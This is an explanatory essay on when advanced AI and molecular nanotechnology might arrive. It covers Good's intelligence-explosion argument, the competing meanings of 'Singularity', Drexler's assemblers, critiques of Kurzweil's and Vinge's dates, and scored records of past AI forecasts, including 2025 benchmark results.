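# Will advanced AI and nanotechnology arrive soon or in the distant future, and what does the answer change now?

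## What might arrive, and what counts as soon?

Since the 1980s, writers on the future of technology have argued about when we will have artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work, and manufacturing systems that build products by putting each molecule exactly where a design calls for it. Proponents of this kind of manufacturing first called it nanotechnology, and many now call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Some writers expected both inventions within a few decades or less, while others put them far off or declined to name a date. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people use one word for several things or summarise similar opinions with different years.

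### Good's argument

The idea that makes the date of advanced AI seem so important predates the 1980s. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) suggested in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the better-known version six years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the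 last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good moves quickly from "better than people" to "explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in the steps. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Because people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

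This reasoning assumes that intelligence can be compared across people and machines, that more of it brings more skill at design, and that the machines will use that skill. Chalmers allows for what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest in building better machines, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. Even if every generation of machines improves on the last, progress may not go far. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total never passes a fixed ceiling. A forecast of an explosion therefore also needs a reason to think that the steps will be large and quick.

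Chalmers also sets a separate time frame for each of three successive stages: human-level AI, AI smarter than the smartest human, and AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Someone can accept Good's feedback loop but think it will start a century from now, or expect human-level AI within five years but doubt that the loop will do much.

Chalmers credits a related argument, about speed alone, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many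 doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for a very large increase in speed.

### What people mean by the Singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or an equation stops giving sensible answers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word into this debate in a 1983 opinion article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied it to a single cause, the creation of intelligence greater than human. He thought our models of the future would fail at that point because something smarter than us would be driving events.

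Vinge listed four routes to this intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. He insisted that the intelligence be superhuman, because without that, he wrote, we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress.

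The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped popularise the word, has something more gradual in mind. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) compares several meanings of the word. More, a philosopher who favours using technology to overcome human limits, describes a "wall", a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and a "surge", in which change is very fast by historical standards but continuous. In a third version, which More associates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI, with no guaranteed place for people.

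Kurzweil argued for the surge. He held that technology grows exponentially, so its growth never becomes infinite, though it may look infinite to anyone who cannot keep up. He also expected people to enhance themselves by merging with their technology, so someone would always understand what was happening, even if that person was no longer an ordinary human.

A date means something different for Vinge's Singularity than for Kurzweil's. Vinge's has a before and an after, so he could ask what the world would look like a day or a month later. Kurzweil's is a rising curve with no sharp boundary, and giving it a year means choosing the point at which the change is large enough to count.

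Chalmers reserves the word "Singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, which he takes to be its core sense. The word is more useful for comparing forecasts if it refers more broadly to a period when technology, usually driven by smarter-than-human intelligence, changes so fast that earlier expectations are no longer a guide. "Intelligence explosion" can then keep its narrower meaning, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so that progress keeps accelerating. This leaves open whether such a loop would cause the Singularity, which Chalmers's usage settles by definition.

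### Two things called nanotechnology

According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974 for semiconductor processes controlled to about a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. In 1986, K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* gave it a far more ambitious meaning.

Drexler observed that all manufacturing, from chipping flint to etching silicon, handles atoms in bulk. He proposed machines that would handle molecules individually. As evidence that such machines were possible, he pointed to the programmable molecular machines already in living cells. For example, a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA.

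In the route Drexler proposed, engineers would first learn to design new proteins and use them as parts for simple molecular machines. Those machines would build tougher ones out of materials such as ceramic, metal or diamond, including what he called assemblers. An assembler is a programmable device that holds a workpiece and brings a reactive molecule up against the right spot so that a bond forms. Chemists call this kind of bond-making mechanosynthesis. An assembler could repeat the operation until it had built almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

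Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* describes machinery that controls the meeting places of reactive molecules, which then react chemically. Drexler rejects the image, common in popular accounts, of tiny fingers picking up single atoms.

Molecular manufacturing means building useful products, including large ones, with machines that place molecules precisely. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that scientists dispute the proposal. Supporters cite theoretical analysis and several plausible ways to achieve it, while opponents want the crucial steps demonstrated in a laboratory.

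Meanwhile, the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed. Drexler says others "hijacked" the word to fund research into nanomaterials. The historian W. Patrick McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, gives a more complicated account, in which Drexler's visions helped attract the attention that more conventional researchers later used to win funding. Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1992, and Senator Al Gore was enthusiastic. But many scientists thought his scenarios were closer to science fiction than to laboratory work, and they wanted someone closer to the research establishment to make the case for funding.

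In *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2007), the engineer Mihail Roco recalls having ten minutes at a White House meeting in March 1999 to propose a national programme. Annual federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $1.2 billion in 2005. The programme needed a definition broad enough to unite chemists, physicists, biologists and engineers, and settled on one based largely on size. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* still describes the field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where unusual properties make new applications possible.

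A coating can meet that definition without containing any moving parts. When McCray surveyed the field in 2005, the main commercial products of nanoscale research were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics. According to Nanotechnology Now's *nanotechnology history*, Drexler was using the term "molecular manufacturing" by 1992 to keep his proposal distinct. The statement "nanotechnology is already here" is therefore true of coatings but irrelevant to assemblers, which are the subject of the long argument over dates.

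Drexler expected AI to speed the design of assemblers, and assemblers to build far faster computers for AI to run on. If he was right, the early arrival of either technology would be a reason to expect the other early too, which is why people so often discussed them together.

### Which milestone?

"Human-level AI" could describe anything from a good conversationalist to a replacement for the whole workforce, so forecasters have tried to be more exact. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. This standard is demanding because it covers tasks such as plumbing and surgery, and excludes machines that do them better than people but at a higher cost.

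A superhuman AI researcher, a narrower milestone than HLMI, is an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could exist while robots still struggled with plumbing, and it could start an intelligence explosion before HLMI arrived. Forecasters also use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A forecast that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability is not a forecast of either milestone.

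Kurzweil's dates show how easily a year can mislead when it is given without the event it refers to. In his exchange with More, he expected researchers to understand the human brain well enough to recreate its powers by 2029, and he later set the Singularity at 2045. These are forecasts of two different events, but a reader who saw only the years, in separate articles, might think two people disagreed by sixteen years.

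### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Even when people agree on the milestone, a single year conveys little of what they believe, because hardly anyone is certain that a technology will arrive in, say, 2038. Their beliefs are better described by a timeline, which AI forecasters now commonly use to mean a probability distribution over the year in which a stated milestone arrives. A timeline assigns some chance to each year and can leave some chance that the milestone never arrives.

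The median is the year by which a person thinks arrival is 50% likely, and the mode is the single most likely year. The median can be much later than the mode, because a technology cannot arrive before today but can be delayed by decades. For example, somebody might think 2029 is the most likely year for a milestone but see only a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034, so "AI by 2029" and "AI by 2034" could both be fair headlines about the same opinion.

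Take two people at the start of 2027 whose medians are the end of 2030 and the end of 2045. Suppose, for simplicity, that each thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. For the first person that yearly chance has to be about 16%, since four years at 16% add up to even odds. For the second it is about 3.6%, over nineteen years. The rest follows by arithmetic:

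| Chance of arrival | Median 2030 | Median 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 41% | 10% |
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | 14% |
| By the end of 2045 | 96% | 50% |
| By the end of 2060 | over 99% | 71% |

The person with the median of 2045 gives a one in ten chance to arrival before 2030. Both forecasts have the same most likely year, 2027, because arrival in any later year requires that the milestone did not arrive earlier. Real forecasts seldom have this shape. Someone who thinks at least a decade of work remains could also have a median of 2045 but give almost no chance to arrival before 2030. The median alone therefore does not show how likely someone thinks an early arrival is.

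Published forecasts rarely give a full probability distribution. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100, which puts his median somewhere between 2040 and 2100. In 2002, More placed his own version of the Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. His "best guess" was around the middle of the century, but he did not specify whether that was a median or a mode.

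### Soon and far

"Soon" and "far" have no fixed length. In Chalmers's argument, human-level AI arriving "before long" means within centuries, a range he made long so that his conclusion would not depend on optimism. Drexler's "ten to fifty years", counted from 1986, runs from 1996 to 2036. Relative dates also move forward as time passes. Vinge knew the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so he gave calendar years, 2005 to 2030, that readers could hold him to.

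The near-term view is that the change is likely within years or a decade or two, and the far-term view is that it will probably take many decades or longer. These labels are convenient but rough, because 2045 is an early date for superhuman AI to someone who expects it in 2150 and a late one to someone who expects it in 2028. Anyone who claims that AI or molecular manufacturing is near or far therefore needs to say which years they mean.

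## Why did early writers disagree about the Singularity's date?

Vinge and Kurzweil both named years by extending the same trend, the growth of computing power. Their critics doubted that faster computers would become smarter ones, or that one smart machine would lead to a runaway series of them, but few disputed the trend itself. They all made these arguments before there were large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text, so we can now check some of their premises.

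### From faster hardware to a date

Three of the four routes to greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge listed in 1993 depended largely on better computers. Computers had improved steadily for decades, and mainly for that reason, he expected such intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Predicting a date from trends in computing power requires knowing how much power is enough. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, where participants disagreed widely about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion.

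Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would probably reach human level only after their hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. If the workshop's pessimists were right about neurons, he thought the Singularity might never happen. In that case, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

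Kurzweil made a more explicit calculation in his 2002 exchange with Max More. He assumed that computing power is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that we gain this knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power. Under these assumptions, computing power grows exponentially. Because spending on computers was also growing exponentially, he expected the doubling time to shrink. By his figures, it had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to two years mid-century and one year by 2002.

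He then estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. Even a thousandfold error in the estimate would move the date by only ten years, at one doubling a year.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from working out how the brain operates. He said that researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he called it conservative to expect the rest by 2029. He predicted that by then a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He put the Singularity in 2045 because he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and other fields would need until then to mature.

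This last step is much weaker than the other two. Calculations per second are easy to count, but the number of brain regions already modelled is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be. Kurzweil's own figures also show software improving more slowly than hardware. He thought programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processors' performance for the price doubled every year. At those rates, between 2002 and 2029 hardware would become more than 100 million times better and programmers only about 23 times more productive.

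More replied that the slower trends would hold back the faster ones. He added that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s. He said such things might delay the transition by a couple of years, or by twenty. Kurzweil answered that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster.

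Vinge took the software problem more seriously as time went on. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge described a possible barrier, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) If this barrier exists, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in hardware brings the same fixed gain. Vinge did not claim that it exists. But when he ranked the possible outcomes in the email debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he put "no Singularity" second, behind a very fast one, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

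Vinge also proposed a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept engineering large systems as deterministic machines, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems instead came from non-deterministic, "biological" methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might find it best to describe those systems in animal terms. Developers of today's leading AI systems train neural networks, which are loosely inspired by brain cells, rather than writing out the behaviour they want line by line. The same question can produce different answers on different runs. By the test Vinge set in 1998, the evidence favours the near-term view. His window for superhuman intelligence closes in four years.

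### Aaronson's case for "far"

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies quantum computing, responded to Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He agreed that superintelligent AI and molecular nanobots were compatible with the laws of physics, and that people might build both within a century. But he was not convinced that the Singularity was near, even if "near" meant before 2300.

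Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, computer science. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem can also always find one quickly. Computer scientists can state this question exactly and know what would count as an answer, but they have no idea how to reach one. Aaronson said that this experience, repeated often enough, teaches people to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first anyway, and not to estimate how long the original one will take. He thought that "How can we build a human-level AI?" should be treated the same way.

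Aaronson was also wary of arguments that rest mainly on nobody having refuted them. For example, he could not name a discovery that would make the proposal to copy a mind into a computer look foolish. But a great deal of neuroscience would come first, and some of it might show that uploading was the wrong goal for reasons nobody had imagined. The further away a goal is, the more time there is for such a discovery, so the lack of an objection today means less. Aaronson said this was one reason he had never taken quantum computers for granted either.

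Another of his reasons was that there was little worth saying about the Singularity yet and a few people were already saying it well, so everyone else could do more good by working on other things. This reason is compatible with almost any arrival date.

Aaronson had worked on AI as a student, including on a team of football-playing robots, and he thought the field was exciting but had a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

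In a comment on Aaronson's essay, Yudkowsky agreed that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because the timing depends on research breakthroughs. But he thought Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that aeroplanes and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off.

This is a good objection to Aaronson's guess of "centuries or millennia", but it barely affects the rest of his essay. His advice to start with easier questions and his warning about distant goals are reasons to be unsure of the date, but not reasons to think it is late. He based the late guess mostly on his impression of the field.

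Another commenter, Michael Vassar, argued that the case for a long slog did not apply to nanotechnology. He could accept that AI might take centuries, but he saw molecular manufacturing as the last stage of precision machining, which had advanced rapidly in the twentieth century and whose end point was already in view.

Looking for an easier question worked very well in AI. Predicting the next word of a text is much easier to define than building a mind. Researchers did not have to settle what intelligence is before training networks on this task, and the resulting systems can write, program and solve mathematical problems. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia now looks far too long. His reason for leaving the subject to others, that there was little to say about it, no longer holds either. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, which makes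 ChatGPT.

### Does AI need a theory of the brain?

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the weak step in Kurzweil's calculation. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but that it would be "a very long time coming".

The research group AI Impacts set out the reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in such detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of neuroscience.

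Some early writers expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as we learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* drew a similar conclusion from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists have a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system but still cannot explain how it "thinks", so the column put human-level AI centuries away.

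In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) rejected the premise that understanding has to come first, arguing that with good enough scans, people could simulate a brain without understanding it.

Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. Nobody has a complete account of how the human brain works, and Kurzweil's deadline for one is only three years away. But they were wrong to claim, in a passage reproduced by the blog alfin2200 (2011), that advanced software would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, since large language models were developed without one. Kurzweil made much the same mistake in 2002, when he based his date for the software on progress in reverse-engineering the brain. If 2029 proves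 a good forecast for human-level AI, it will be for a different reason from the one he gave.

### Does each improvement get harder?

Hanson's main criticism of Vinge concerned the intelligence explosion, not when human-level AI would arrive. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so further improvements may get harder as fast as the workers get smarter. Computers had already made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law.

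In the email debate, Hanson also argued that the speed of brains or computers does not seem tightly linked to the rate of economic progress. Progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, though human brains ran no faster. Computers had then become enormously faster without much change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to show an effect, but could dominate it within decades. Hanson granted that this was plausible, but calculated that the economy might then double every two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That rate would still be extraordinary, since the world economy now takes roughly two decades to double.

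Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, modelled economic growth since 10,000 BC and found that the economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about 150 years.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam quantified the idea that improvements get harder. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the team that built it. Naam calculated that it could design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That successor has a smaller edge over its own designer, so its gain is only the square root of √2, or 19%. The next gain is 9%. Multiplied together, the gains come to 2^(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2, so the AI's intelligence levels off at twice its starting level.

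The ceiling comes from the odd assumption that the size of each improvement depends on the size of the one before. Research does not usually work like that. Generations of engineers have kept improving computers by continuing to work, without getting any smarter. Suppose we keep Naam's assumption that difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, but let the AI work continuously, at a rate proportional to its intelligence *I*. Reaching level *I* then takes a total effort of *I*², and effort accumulates at the rate *I*. This gives 2*I* × d*I*/d*t* = *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = ½. Intelligence rises at a steady pace, with neither an explosion nor a ceiling. If the number of copies at work also grows exponentially, intelligence grows exponentially too.

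Kurzweil and Moravec had found that their own equations were just as sensitive to assumptions. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, the equations reach infinity in a finite time. None of these writers had measurements that could show which relationship holds for the design of intelligent machines.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objected on other grounds to Naam's argument, which was based on computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger. Many of the discouraging results in that field concern exact solutions to the worst possible cases. Finding the exact shortest route through a set of cities, for example, can be impossibly slow, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Gwern also objected that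 Naam held the AI's computing resources fixed, and argued that a small advantage on each task can add up to a large advantage overall.

Naam cited protein folding as a problem that had stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, without solving the quantum mechanics equations that Naam called intractable. This weakens his example, but it shows only that AI can find good approximations to very hard problems. Naam could accept that and still deny that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate.

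Naam's best evidence is Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people and, he guessed, millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next generation. Each doubling still took roughly the same time, so the feedback loop produced exponential growth but no explosion. One can reply that only half of the loop was improving, because Intel's engineers still thought at human speed. If AI did all of their work, that limit would disappear, and Intel's history does not show what would happen then.

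Naam also thought that companies had little incentive to build "strong" AI, meaning sentient machines with wills of their own, because nobody wants a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. He did foresee great demand for an assistant that could carry out complex instructions, and believed that it would not need to be sentient. He was right about the demand, and companies have spent heavily to meet it. But an assistant that can do any intellectual task would be superhuman AI in the sense that matters for a timeline, whether or not it feels anything. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, the journalist George Dvorsky told Naam that a powerful AI would not need sentience or human-like reasoning to transform the world.

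### Possible, fast or beyond understanding

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who contributed to Hanson's collection, noticed that people were using "the singularity" for at least three claims: that superintelligence will exist, that progress will become extremely fast, and that we cannot know what comes afterwards. Much of the early argument is easier to understand once we know which claim a writer was disputing.

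Hardly any of these sceptics thought superintelligence was impossible. Aaronson, Naam, and Allen and Greaves all allowed that it might come. Vinge knew of Roger Penrose's and John Searle's philosophical arguments that machines could never think, but none of these critics relied on them. Allen and Greaves disputed how soon human-level AI would arrive. In Hanson's collection, More had no doubt that it would arrive eventually, but he did not expect superintelligence to follow at once, because even very fast minds would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and persuade other people to cooperate.

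The success of large language models therefore counts heavily against Allen and Greaves, because it shows that people can build very capable AI without understanding the brain. It counts much less against More or Hanson, because it doesn't show how quickly such AI would improve itself or how quickly the rest of the world would change.

William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Modest disagreements about each quantity can produce very different estimates. Hertling expected the Singularity sooner than Naam did, but did not claim that Naam was wrong.

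Vinge's commentators objected most often to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson argued that any creature with human-level powers of abstraction could understand a higher intelligence at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Aaronson made a related point from computer science, that every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other one, given enough time and memory. Gwern doubted that this helps much in practice, because an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but no real ant ever will. Finney observed that insects can predict some of what people do, since butterflies are good at avoiding us.

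By 1998 Vinge found a more "level-headed" picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible, although his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. Hanson, who had hoped to test a precise theory, concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Hanson wrote that Vinge's opinions about how soon it would arrive were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them.

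## How accurate have past forecasts of AI been?

People gave dates for human-level AI well before Vinge and Kurzweil did, and several of those dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. The same year, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

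All four examples appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open. Such a list shows that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades, but not how often they are wrong or whether their colleagues agreed with them. Many colleagues disagreed. In the 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made well-known public predictions by then, and most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

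### Counting the predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, rather than relying on anecdotes. Of these predictions, 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

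People had phrased these predictions in many ways, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. If someone had given a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it. Some of these choices make a large difference. For example, taking the midpoint could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though they probably express similar opinions.

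The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The predictions also clustered 16 to 25 years after they were made, a range that included 21 of the 62 the paper attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away to embarrass the researcher before retirement.

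Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time for it to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to expect poor forecasts whatever the data showed. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but human-level AI has never yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. For example, mathematicians seldom try to predict when famous unsolved problems will be solved.

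### A misread column

The most striking claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, found that the public data did not record who was an expert (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and the paper had apparently counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts and the other 33 as non-experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

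Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. His reasons were that experts still disagreed widely, many of their predicted dates had proved wrong, and the research on expertise still applied.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by people's actual fields, and this time the groups differed. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions. Futurists did so in 47% of theirs, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. Half of the predictions from everyone else placed it more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions.

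AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and most repeat predictions by the same person from the data, and added some missing predictions. The resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people in neither field who were not futurists. These groups had only 6 to 16 members each, so the exact years mean little, but the order is plausible. The AGI researchers may know more, or people may choose to work on AGI because they already think it is close. AI Impacts also found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, possibly because people with exciting opinions are more likely to announce them.

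The old joke that AI is always twenty years away has some support, because predictions made before 2000 and those made after it put AI about the same number of years ahead. But a 2010 forecast that AI was twenty years away points to 2030, so it has not yet failed.

It is also hard to guess in advance whose predictions to trust. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of the field. By any reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but they were wildly wrong and he was prescient. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions from a 1999 book found them surprisingly good, though his own grading was very inaccurate.

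All the forecasts of human-level AI that have failed so far were too early, because a forecast of a later year, such as 2100, can't be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. To see errors in both directions, we need forecasts of things that have already happened or that we can measure every year.

### Forecasts for 2025

Researchers now score many AI forecasts, and some early results were encouraging. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the experts had been about right overall. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found more uneven results in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and overestimated other measures, such as computing power and the number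 of research papers.

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a larger exercise for 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results. The 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers, and they expected AI to advance quickly. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Their median forecasts for the end of the year compare with the results as follows:

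| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
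| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement guessed somewhat too high, which roughly cancelled out the earlier underestimates.

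The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Participants expected only half of what the companies earned, even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anybody else. The survey's starting figure was several months old, which explains some of the error. But even someone who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, while revenue grew almost fivefold.

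They also underestimated one of the dangers. OpenAI rates how much its models could help people make biological, chemical and similar weapons. That rating rose from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which the median participant had given a 30% chance. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave novices substantial help.

Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it. Between 70% and 87% did on each of the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue, where people were much too confident. Everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers, though, so a single surprise could make many ranges wrong at once.

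### Eighteen months of underestimates

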